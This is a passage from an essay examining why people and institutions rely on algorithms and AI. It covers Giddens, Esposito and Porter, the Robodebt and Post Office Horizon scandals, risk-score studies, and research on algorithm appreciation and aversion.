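### When blind trust is a mistake

If Luhmann and Giddens are right, Nowotny needs to show more than that people trust algorithms they don't understand, because people also trust lifts and anaesthetics without understanding them. She needs to identify a more specific mistake, such as treating a 14% risk as a certainty or trusting a system that nobody has checked.

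Giddens's work suggests a way to judge the second kind of mistake. People can reasonably trust a staircase without checking it because inspectors and engineers have checked others like it, and he notes that technical knowledge is subject to impersonal tests and public criticism. AI systems vary widely in how much checking they receive. The developers of QRISK3 published their methods and test results. The company behind COMPAS, the reoffending tool in the Loomis case, treated its formula as a trade secret, although outsiders could still compare the scores with what defendants later did. When a chatbot advises someone to leave a job, usually nobody checks the advice. A person could trust all three systems in the same frame of mind and with equally little understanding, but their trust in QRISK3 would be much better founded than their trust in the chatbot.

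Grundmann, in *We can't trust experts, but we can't live without them*, separates specialists, who apply established rules to familiar problems, from advisers, who recommend what to do when the facts are uncertain or values conflict. He notes that people delegated specialist tasks to automated systems, such as autopilots, long before the recent wave of AI. A chatbot works in both roles. It may correct a spreadsheet formula and then, in the same window and tone, tell the user whether to move in with a partner. The user has good evidence that it is competent at the first task and may wrongly carry that trust over to the second. Similarly, Giddens wrote that the reliable image of science "spills over" into respect for most technical specialists.

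People could make this kind of mistake without craving certainty, just by generalising from their experience, as they do when they ask a good doctor for advice about money.

### Where people meet the system

Most people encounter an abstract system through someone who represents it, at what Giddens calls an "access point". Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, but they see the cabin crew, whose calm probably reassures them as much as any crash statistics. Experts also keep a good deal out of sight. Patients would trust hospital staff less if they knew about every mistake on the wards, and Giddens writes that experts generally assume people prefer not to see how often luck plays a part. But access points can also damage trust, because they remind people that the system's operators are fallible. Someone whose heating engineers keep failing to fix the boiler may decide to learn to repair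 it.

The doctor is the access point for a heart calculator, and can explain that 14% means about one in seven and that the figure is rough. A chatbot usually has no human representative. The company that makes it chooses its manner, which reassures users as the cabin crew's cheerfulness reassures passengers. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding*, Elena Esposito argues that systems like ChatGPT can take part in communication without understanding it, because users make their own information out of the text. If so, people can find a chatbot useful without believing it has a mind. But they can't see the hesitation or worried look that might have revealed a human adviser's uncertainty.

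Leonardi and Leavell (2026), in *Knowing Enough to Be Dangerous*, studied what happens when experts let a system's output stand by itself. They used 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation to compare two regional planning bodies in the western United States, which they call Ocean and Mountain. Both had adopted UrbanSim, an AI simulation that predicts how a policy would affect housing, jobs, land prices and traffic over 20 years, down to individual plots of land.

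Planners at Ocean showed the public detailed 3D scenes and emphasised how sophisticated the model was. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), the planners spoke of the results as things that "will happen". Audiences became so absorbed in the scenes that they began to confuse them with the real future, and they no longer saw much need for planners. Mountain's planners used ordinary charts, limited the detail and kept discussions about what residents wanted separate from the modelling. People there still saw the results as abstract and the planners as necessary guides. Leonardi and Leavell call the problem at Ocean "artificial certainty".

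Both places used the same software, so it can't explain the difference by itself. A universal craving for certainty can't either, since people in Mountain presumably had it too. The way experts presented the forecasts seems to have mattered a great deal. But with only two organisations, it is hard to rule out other differences between the regions, including whatever led their planners to choose such different approaches.

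It is also unclear whether Mountain's residents were better off. Leonardi and Leavell focus mainly on how experts keep their authority, and Mountain's planners kept theirs partly by limiting the public's role in modelling. Residents may have doubted the simulation but trusted the planners, whose judgement was just as hard to check.

Mountain's success suggests that experts can admit to uncertainty without losing their standing. *Representing Uncertainty in Global Climate Change Science and Policy* (Shackley and Wynne, 1996) found something similar among climate scientists. Those who dealt with policymakers had to discuss the uncertainty in their simulations, but many found ways to do so without weakening the authority of their science. The experts Giddens describes, who hide the role of luck, may therefore be more cautious than they need to be.

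Planners and scientists have their own positions to protect when they decide how certain to sound. Sergeeva, Leonardi and Faraj, in *Strategic Organization*, propose studying organisations as places where people dispute which ways of knowing are legitimate, and where authority shifts as algorithmic outputs gain legitimacy. The historian Theodore Porter had already argued that officials in a weak position use numbers to protect themselves.

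### Algorithms and oracles

Esposito thinks that predictive algorithms have changed what a prediction is. In the modern view, the future doesn't exist yet, so nobody can know it. *Can a Predicted Future Still Be an Open Future?* (Esposito, Hofmann and Coloni, 2024) describes how people have spent the last few centuries managing the resulting uncertainty with probability, calculated from information available in the present. Traditional statistics produces averages that may fit nobody, such as 1.4 children per family. In *The Future of Prediction*, Esposito writes that algorithms instead "claim to foresee the future" by giving a score to a single person or event.

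She sees a resemblance to divination. People who consulted a diviner wanted to know whether their own marriage would succeed or when to sow their wheat, and had no interest in averages. The diviner looked for patterns in a liver or the flight of birds without trying to explain their causes, much as a machine-learning system finds correlations in data. In both cases, people cannot follow the method and want guidance more than understanding.

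The analogy makes sense of Nowotny's otherwise odd claim that opacity adds to an algorithm's authority. People who believed in a cosmic order beyond human understanding would expect its signs to be obscure. The analogy also suggests reasons for consulting an algorithm that have little to do with certainty. CASTAC's anthropology blog post *On Algorithmic Divination* points out that divination can relieve people of responsibility as well as answer their questions. A general who loses a battle on a day the omens favoured need not take all the blame. The philosopher Carissa Véliz sees power as a link between oracles and AI. In *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, an article based on her book *Prophecy*, she calls predictions "power plays" and advises readers to ask who benefits if they believe one.

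Lazaro (2023) develops the comparison at length in *Algorithmic Divination* and acknowledges that the method has limits. One is that a score is less personal than it appears. A QRISK3 result is a statistic about a group, just as the average of 1.4 children is. Esposito is right that algorithms address individuals, and this may well affect how people respond, but it doesn't mean the algorithms no longer rely on averages.

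A more serious difference from divination is that people can score algorithmic forecasts against outcomes. When a divination failed, Esposito writes, people concluded that someone had misread the signs and kept believing in divination. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 14% risk and 300 of them fall ill instead of about 140, the model underestimated the risk, and no one can explain the error away by reinterpreting the 14%.

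In practice, these checks are often incomplete. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. An online shop may count a sale as a successful prediction even if the customer bought the product only because the shop recommended it, and it doesn't learn how the customer would have reacted to products it never showed. Even when good records exist, the person with the score rarely sees them. To that person, trusting an algorithm may feel much like trusting an oracle, although other people may be able to check the algorithm's predictions. The analogy may fit chatbots better than risk scores, because some people consult chatbots like oracles and nobody records how most of their advice turns out.

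Another difference, according to Giddens, is that people in earlier societies could ignore the pronouncements of priests and sorcerers and get on with their daily lives, but nobody today can opt out of expert knowledge altogether. Someone who thinks credit scores are nonsense will still struggle to get a mortgage with a bad one, because the bank relies on the score whether or not the applicant believes in it.

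Nowotny fears that people will lose their belief in an open future, partly because they mistake probabilities for facts. Esposito gives a different reason to value uncertainty, arguing that "shared uncertainty about the future is also a resource". This would be true even if everyone read their scores correctly. Homeowners, for example, pool the risk of fire through insurance because none of them knows whose house will burn. If a forecast could identify the houses, their owners could not buy affordable cover, and the other homeowners would have no reason to buy it.

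### Who is most certain about a technology

The theories so far mostly treat the public as one group facing the experts. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, found differences among non-experts when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles for his 1990 book *Inventing Accuracy*. Engineers who worked on guidance knew many reasons why the official accuracy figures might be wrong. People who were committed to the missile programme but did not produce the technical knowledge themselves had few doubts, while opponents, including people who favoured bomber aircraft, had many. Uncertainty was therefore high among those closest to the technical work, lower among those at a middle distance and high again among those furthest away. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the "certainty trough" (MacKenzie, 1998).

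The table applies the idea to an algorithm that scores welfare claims for fraud.

| Position | Missile guidance | Welfare fraud score | Expected doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | Guidance engineers | Data scientists who built the model | High |
| Committed users | Officials in the missile programme | Managers who bought the model and defend it | Low |
| Outsiders and opponents | Supporters of bomber aircraft | Claimants and their lawyers | High |

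MacKenzie's pattern links certainty to a person's position, whereas a craving for certainty is a personal trait. Suppose a data scientist who helped build the fraud model becomes the manager responsible for its results. She should become more certain about the scores after her promotion if her certainty depends on her position, but her view should stay much the same if it depends on her own need for certainty.

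The trough probably depends on commitment to a technology and distance from its errors, and not on use alone. Among programmers, trust in AI has fallen as use has spread. In its 2025 survey of developers, which it discusses in *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* (2026), Stack Overflow found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Only 29% trusted the tools' output to be accurate, down from 40%, and more developers distrusted it than trusted it. Programmers can often see within minutes that a piece of code doesn't work, and many have no stake in the tool's reputation. A welfare manager may wait months to learn whether a flagged claimant really committed fraud, or may never find out, and has a purchase to justify in the meantime.

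AI developers may also be less doubtful than the trough implies. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among climate modellers, argued that people who build a model can become too attached to it to see its faults. Scientists in neighbouring fields, who understood the atmosphere but had no stake in the model, were sometimes better judges. Her objection applies more strongly to AI companies, whose staff often have a financial interest in the product. They may also learn less from working closely on it than missile engineers learned from their work, because the people who train a large language model often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

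Researchers could test this by asking data scientists, managers, caseworkers and claimants to estimate the same quantity, such as how many of every 100 flagged claims are fraudulent. Comparing their answers with the true figure would show which group overestimates the score's accuracy and which is most certain about it. If the researchers also measured how much each person dislikes uncertainty, they could see whether this dislike predicts the errors better than the person's job does.

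## The institutional explanation: numbers protect those who decide

A welfare manager has a practical reason to use a fraud score, whatever she believes about its accuracy. If a decision turns out badly, she can show that she applied the same procedure to everyone. On this view, organisations rely on algorithms because their staff have to answer to others, even if none of them craves certainty.

### Why officials adopt rules

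The historian Theodore Porter made the best-known version of this argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argues that officials adopted strict numerical rules mainly where they faced distrust from outsiders and needed a defence. His explanation differs from the natural assumption that governments took up quantitative methods because they had worked so well in science.

One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a flood-control project to exceed its costs, but left the engineers much freedom to decide what counted as a benefit. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies then attacked their figures. Over the following decades, the agencies developed increasingly uniform rules for valuing benefits in money. An engineer facing a hostile lawyer needs a method that someone else could repeat,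 because professional opinion is not enough.

Porter contrasts the engineers with British actuaries in the 1850s. When a parliamentary committee wanted standard rules for judging whether a life insurance company was sound, leading actuaries replied that no formula could replace an experienced actuary's judgement. They were at least as good at arithmetic as the engineers, but they had enough standing to refuse the committee's request.

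*Book review trust in numbers* (Surfing Complexity, 2024) concludes from Porter's account that professions became more rigorous because people distrusted them, "not because the quantitative approaches yielded better results". This describes the motive but doesn't settle whether the results were better. A rule that engineers adopt to protect themselves might still prevent some useless dams from being built.

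Porter writes that "quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He also sees a democratic value in it, and says in Triple Canopy's *The Greatest Number* that the ideal of following strict rules "enforces a kind of equality", since nobody gets special treatment. This appeal is impartiality, which is different from certainty. A school that allocates its last places by lottery is impartial but predicts nothing. Officials who mainly want protection should be content with a rule that everyone knows is often wrong, provided that it applies to everyone, while those who want certainty should prefer a rule that seems accurate.

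### When following the score is safer

Political scientists call a related idea blame avoidance. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood applied the idea to public organisations and wrote that one way they defend themselves is to replace personal discretion with set procedures.

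A simple calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a caseworker doubts a fraud flag. If she follows it and it is wrong, she receives one unit of blame, because she can say she followed procedure. If she overrules it and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, she receives ten, because the mistake is hers alone. Let *p* be the probability she gives to the flag being wrong. Her expected blame is *p* if she follows the flag and 10 × (1 − *p*) if she overrules it, so overruling is safer for her only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A caseworker who is 80% sure that the flag is wrong will therefore still follow it, even though she doesn't treat the score as a fact.

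Blame also depends on which mistakes people discover. Newspapers may report it when a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Judges who want to avoid blame should therefore follow high risk scores more readily than low ones. Judges who crave certainty should follow both equally, because both seem to remove doubt.

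Having to answer for a decision can also make people defer less to a system. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students simulated flight tasks and an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. This suggests that people check a system more carefully when they must answer for results, but the caseworker mostly answers for procedure.

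### Exact debts that nobody owed

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a system of business rules", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Unlike predictive algorithms that produce risk scores, it did not learn from data or give probabilities. But it did estimate how much a person had earned in a particular fortnight, and the government treated the estimate as a fact.

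Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers, but these often covered a whole year. When the tax and benefit records didn't match and the person didn't resolve the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit in the second half, correctly reporting no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit is $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100.

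| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $150 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850, and a 10% penalty raises the demand to $6,435, although the person owes nothing. Averaging understates income in the first half of the year by as much as it overstates it in the second, but the errors don't cancel out because the person claimed no benefit in the first half.

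The method gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains on Austaxpolicy that steady earnings are unlikely among the many recipients who don't work standard full-time hours. The method is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

Before Robodebt, the department used averaging sparingly. It picked about 20,000 mismatched files a year for manual review, and staff asked employers for details if the recipient couldn't explain the mismatch. According to the Royal Commission's overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), recipients under Robodebt had to disprove the figure themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.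 The department often sent letters to old addresses, and it raised averaged debts against people who didn't reply. By 27 January 2017, it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The scheme ended after court challenges in 2019. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, and the Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Some people had paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't disprove the debt, and they may have done so without trusting the calculation.

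### Why the scheme survived

The department had reason to doubt its figures from the start. In 2014 its own analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Some of those differences may have been small, but nobody who read the analysis could reasonably think that averaging usually gave the right answer.

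The government cared more about another number, the $1.7 billion it expected to save over five years from the package of measures that included Robodebt. The Royal Commission described public servants going to great lengths "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings", under intense pressure and with doubts left unspoken or unheard. The savings figure was also a bad prediction, because officials had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size.

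Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. The proposal falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

When public criticism grew in late 2016, people at each level found a document to rely on. An in-house lawyer wrote a new opinion supporting averaging "as a last resort" without citing any legislation or case law. The Royal Commission called the opinion "cover". The head of Social Services assured the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, that the scheme was lawful. According to the summary from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, he took no steps to check. The Ombudsman gave that assurance substantial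 weight in an April 2017 report, which ministers then cited as proof that the scheme was legal. Such a document protects whoever cites it, even if they don't know whether the debts are correct.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people the Royal Commission had referred and found that two had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled officials in the other department in 2015, and the second had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. To explain the 2015 case, the report pointed to a rushed timetable, staff who were profoundly ignorant of social security law, and a senior manager who put unreasonable pressure on them to deliver.

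The report cleared Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. His portfolio alone had submitted 51 proposals for that budget, and ministers on the budget committee worked mainly from summaries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission accepted that ministers had to trust this process to get through their work. They were trusting a system they couldn't check, much as Luhmann would expect.

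The two inquiries disagree about what some officials believed. The Royal Commission thought it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed the legal problem had gone away. The later inquiry concluded that several officials had come to think the law didn't need to change. If so, blame avoidance doesn't explain their part in the scheme, and ignorance and haste explain it better. Neither inquiry set out to measure anyone's wish for certainty, so the lack of findings about it is only weak evidence that it played no part.

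Robodebt also fits blame avoidance better than it fits Porter's theory. The engineers Porter studied made their rules explicit so that critics could check them, but the Australian debt notices didn't explain the calculation. Those engineers were also responding to other people's distrust, whereas in Robodebt the government distrusted the people it was scoring.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed remedies that were institutional too, including a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain explanation of how the process works, and access for independent experts to its rules.

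### Presuming that the computer is right

A legal rule can make courts treat a computer's output as reliable even if nobody in the courtroom feels sure of it, as happened in the Post Office scandal in England and Wales. The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, over shortfalls that appeared in its accounting software, Horizon. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a computer that was not working properly. Horizon kept accounts and made no predictions, so the case does not show how people interpret probabilities.

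The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the law on computer evidence changed. Under a 1984 act, anyone using a computer's output as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended dropping this requirement. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the defence can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it worked.

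A subpostmaster would have struggled to find such evidence, since the Post Office controlled the system. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Kidron raised the same problem in the House of Lords in March 2026, asking how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that the Post Office was still arguing that "the computer cannot be wrong", this time about Capture, the system it had used before Horizon.

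An amendment in that debate would have abolished the presumption, but Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew it after the government indicated that it would change court rules instead. Another peer told the House of Lords, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, that a minister's letter listed stricter requirements in France, Germany and India, and observed that criminal justice had not ground to a halt there. In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, approved draft amendments for consultation with peers. But its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) also mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof that a computer worked correctly in every case that uses its output.

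That concern explains much of the courts' position. Computer evidence appears in huge numbers of routine prosecutions, including driving offences, and checking every system would slow the courts down. Like the ministers with 51 proposals, the courts presume reliability to get through their work. They do this more to save effort than to avoid blame, although the presumption did protect the Post Office.

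The presumption makes even less sense for predictive algorithms. Probable Futures, a research project that responded to the ministry, points out that the justice system now uses the uncertain outputs of probabilistic models as evidence. A cash register that works correctly gives the right total, but a risk model can work exactly as designed and still give a 70% score to someone who will never offend. Even with proof that the model was "operating correctly", a court wouldn't know how much weight to give the score.

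### Do officials follow scores blindly?

Organisations may push their staff towards the score, but studies of police, judges and civil servants give mixed evidence on how closely staff follow it. The best-known studies examined risk tools that predate today's chatbots, so they can't show how officials respond to a system that produces fluent arguments for its recommendations.

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), the sociologists Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin compared their fieldwork in a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court in the United States. Supporters in both places promoted algorithms as more objective and efficient than human discretion. Many of the police officers and legal professionals who were supposed to use the tools feared that they would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely, so they were slow to use them or obscured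 the data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation without removing it.

Their findings complicate the idea that numbers protect those who decide. A crime forecast may protect a police chief who has to explain where patrols went, but it exposes an officer who ignored it to blame. Managers therefore have more reason to buy such a tool than officers have to use it. Ethnography of two organisations can't show how common this is, but it shows that an organisation can rely on an algorithm in public while many of its staff do not.

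In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia's statewide use of risk scores in felony sentencing. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk offenders from prison. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to high-scoring defendants and shorter ones to low-scoring defendants. But judges also systematically departed from the scores. The tool scored young people higher because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time.

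Judges have high standing and secure jobs, so the fact that they kept their discretion is consistent with Porter's argument. Their leniency towards young defendants is harder to explain by blame avoidance, since a decision to release a young man with a high score could end up in the newspapers. The judges seem to have treated the scores as some information about risk, rather than as knowledge of the future, and then given weight to something else, such as how much punishment an 18-year-old deserves.

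Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested deference more directly in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, they asked people to make decisions about teachers' jobs. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave reason to doubt it. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None of the experiments showed that people followed the algorithm more than the human expert.

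This counts against one step in Nowotny's argument, the claim that people credit algorithms with superior knowledge. It is weaker evidence about blame, because survey participants have no supervisor or press to worry about. A fairer test of the institutional explanation would give caseworkers identical scores and tell half of them that a manager will review every decision to overrule a score. If that half followed the scores more often but thought them no more accurate than the other half did, fear of blame would be the likely reason.

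The second Dutch experiment did find what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call "selective adherence". Participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. A general desire for certainty doesn't explain this, because a prediction that contradicts a stereotype is just as definite as one that confirms it. The participants may have used the prediction as permission to do what they were already inclined to do.

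The pattern did not appear among the civil servants in the third experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. Following a discriminatory score also no longer looked safe, because officials could now expect blame for it.

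There is less evidence about officials' use of generative AI. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, argues that fluent, human-sounding text encourages lawyers and judges to defer to it, but supports this with legal reasoning and individual cases, not measurements. In one of these cases, in July 2025, the US federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion that misdescribed rulings and contained invented quotations. Neals later told a senator that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Because this broke the rules of the judge's office, it offered no protection from blame, and saving time seems a more likely motive.

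### People with nobody to answer to

The institutional explanation accounts well for why organisations adopt scores and why some employees follow scores they doubt. But a number protects an official only if courts, voters or journalists accept it as a defence, and their acceptance also needs explaining. Porter argues that they value impartial treatment. Nowotny could reply that they also believe the number is true, and both accounts may be partly right. The Australian debts were impartial in that the same rule applied to everyone, but this was not much of a defence once newspapers reported that the debts were wrong.

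The institutional explanation accounts for much less when people consult AI privately. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job has no manager to satisfy and no official record to maintain. She may want something to tell her partner if the decision goes badly, or hope to feel less responsible for it herself, as people who consulted diviners sometimes did. But if blame avoidance includes avoiding self-reproach, the explanation becomes a claim about private feelings, which studies of courts and welfare offices can't test. If she acts on the reply, the reason must be what she wants from it or how useful earlier replies have been.

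## The performance explanation: people rely on what works and saves effort

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job may have asked it fifty other things that month. If it fixed her spreadsheet, translated a letter and found the right tax form, she has some evidence that it gives good answers. She can follow its advice on the strength of that experience, without craving certainty. On this view, people rely on algorithms much as they rely on a good map, and check the answers only when that seems worth the effort.

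Performance can fully explain people's reliance on these systems only if the systems are good and people rely on them more when they perform better.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person. A clinician can study the file, perhaps interview the person, and form a judgement, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula fitted to past cases. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on questions such as who would succeed in training, reoffend on parole or recover from a mental illness. In all but one, the formula did at least roughly as well as the clinician.

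William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies from medicine and psychology in 2000. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, depending on how the reviewers did the analysis. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, though many of them would have considered the interview their main advantage.

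Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. An expert may judge the same file differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same answer. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas, which gave every factor equal weight, often beat experts. It is therefore reasonable for people to trust such a formula over a professional.

Meehl also described a case in which we should overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but we know he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't account for. Experts tend to make too many such exceptions, though, which makes their predictions less accurate.

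Most psychologists did not adopt the formulas even though they worked, and Meehl was still complaining about this three decades later. Performance is evidently not enough to make people rely on a method, at least when the method threatens their professional standing.

An algorithm can also outperform an expert without being very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS, the reoffending tool in the Loomis case, against people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. COMPAS was correct about 65% of the time, and the majority vote of a group of these amateurs about 67%. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) showed that the amateurs had benefited from learning the right answer after every case, feedback that judges don't get. Without it, or with more information to weigh,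 people often did worse than the algorithms. So a court may have good reason to prefer the score to a judge's hunch, although the score is wrong for roughly one defendant in three.

### Appreciation and aversion

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore tested whether ordinary people welcome algorithmic advice. In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and could then revise their guess. Everyone saw the same number, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. Those who believed it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from people.

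This preference weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey seem to have found the opposite in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants and a statistical model both predicted outcomes such as how well business students had done on their course, using data from the students' applications. Some participants watched the model perform first, and then everyone chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or on human ones, usually their own. In the first experiment, most people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it, and most who had seen it perform rejected it. Even people who had watched the model beat the human forecasts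 were less willing to use it, and participants forgave their own mistakes more easily than the model's.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants got no feedback, so they had only their general expectations of algorithms to go on. Dietvorst's participants had similar expectations until they saw errors. The experiments also asked for different things, since it is easier to shift a guess towards some advice than to hand over the whole decision. (People accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output, which may have more to do with control than with accuracy.)

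Neither result fits the performance explanation perfectly. Logg's participants trusted an algorithm whose record they had never seen, and Dietvorst's participants abandoned one that had outperformed them. People do respond to performance, but they seem to compare an algorithm with a near-perfect standard when they should compare it with the alternative.

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti developed this idea in 2020, finding that people were less willing to use even the best available algorithm when the outcome was harder to predict. In such cases a good algorithm is reliably somewhat wrong, while a human guess is usually worse but might be exactly right, and participants liked that chance. The experiments are difficult to reconcile with Nowotny's argument, which implies that people turn to algorithms most where the future is most uncertain.

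An error can put people off only if they notice it, as programmers do when their code fails. But the woman deciding about her job will never find out what would have happened if she had ignored the advice.

### When checking pays

Checking takes time, and that time is often worth more than the losses that checking would prevent. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if the user acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the value of the time spent checking. If a check always catches and corrects the error, checking is worthwhile only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The table uses invented but plausible figures.

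| Question to a chatbot | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed a film, for a pub quiz | 2% | £5 | £0.10 | £1 | No |
| A formula for a household budget | 3% | £60 | £1.80 | £4 | No |
| Whether two medicines are safe together | 3% | £10,000 | £300 | £5 | Yes |
| Whether to leave a job | Unknown | £20,000 | Unknown | No full check exists | Can't say |

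The chatbot is equally likely to be wrong about the budget and the medicines, so a sensible person could trust it equally on both and still check only the medicines. Checks also miss errors. If rereading an answer catches only one error in five, it prevents only a fifth of the expected loss, and even a quick reread may not be worth the time.

Under this rule, people can reasonably let more errors through when a system improves. Suppose a firm uses AI to copy figures from invoices, each error costs £50 and each check costs £5. Checking saves money as long as the error rate is above 10%. At a rate of 20%, the firm checks everything, spends £500 per hundred invoices and lets no errors through. If a better system cuts the rate to 2%, the firm should stop checking. Its expected cost falls to £100 per hundred invoices, but two errors per hundred invoices now go uncaught, where none did before.

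Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They had three language models label each incident according to whether people had relied on AI without adequate checks. The number of these cases rose, but their share of all reported incidents stayed fairly steady. More people using AI for more things would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence that the typical user has become careless.

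Some failures clearly break the rule that people rely on what works. In 2023 two New York lawyers got in trouble with a federal judge over a brief that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Looking up a case takes minutes, and citing an invented one can damage a career. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT said he hadn't realised that it could make cases up. He may have weighed the risk against the effort saved, as people ordinarily do, but believed the chance of error was close to zero. The performance explanation describes how people decide given what they believe, but it can't explain why they believe it.

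Who bears the loss from an error also matters. A wrong fraud flag might mean an awkward phone call for the caseworker, while the claimant loses a month's rent. If the caseworker considers only her own loss, she will check far too little. Under Robodebt, the government went further and made recipients do the checking.

Some evidence suggests that effort matters in its own right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people who take less pleasure in effortful thinking (a low "need for cognition") were more likely to overrely on AI. They also point out that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an answer without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. Both behaviors could occur without a dislike of uncertainty, since a tired person might accept an answer that they know is doubtful.

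### How predictable are people's lives?

Relying on these systems is reasonable only if they are good at the task. Nowotny is most doubtful about predicting social behaviour, and the best-known test of such prediction supports her.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. The data came from a study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Teams had almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

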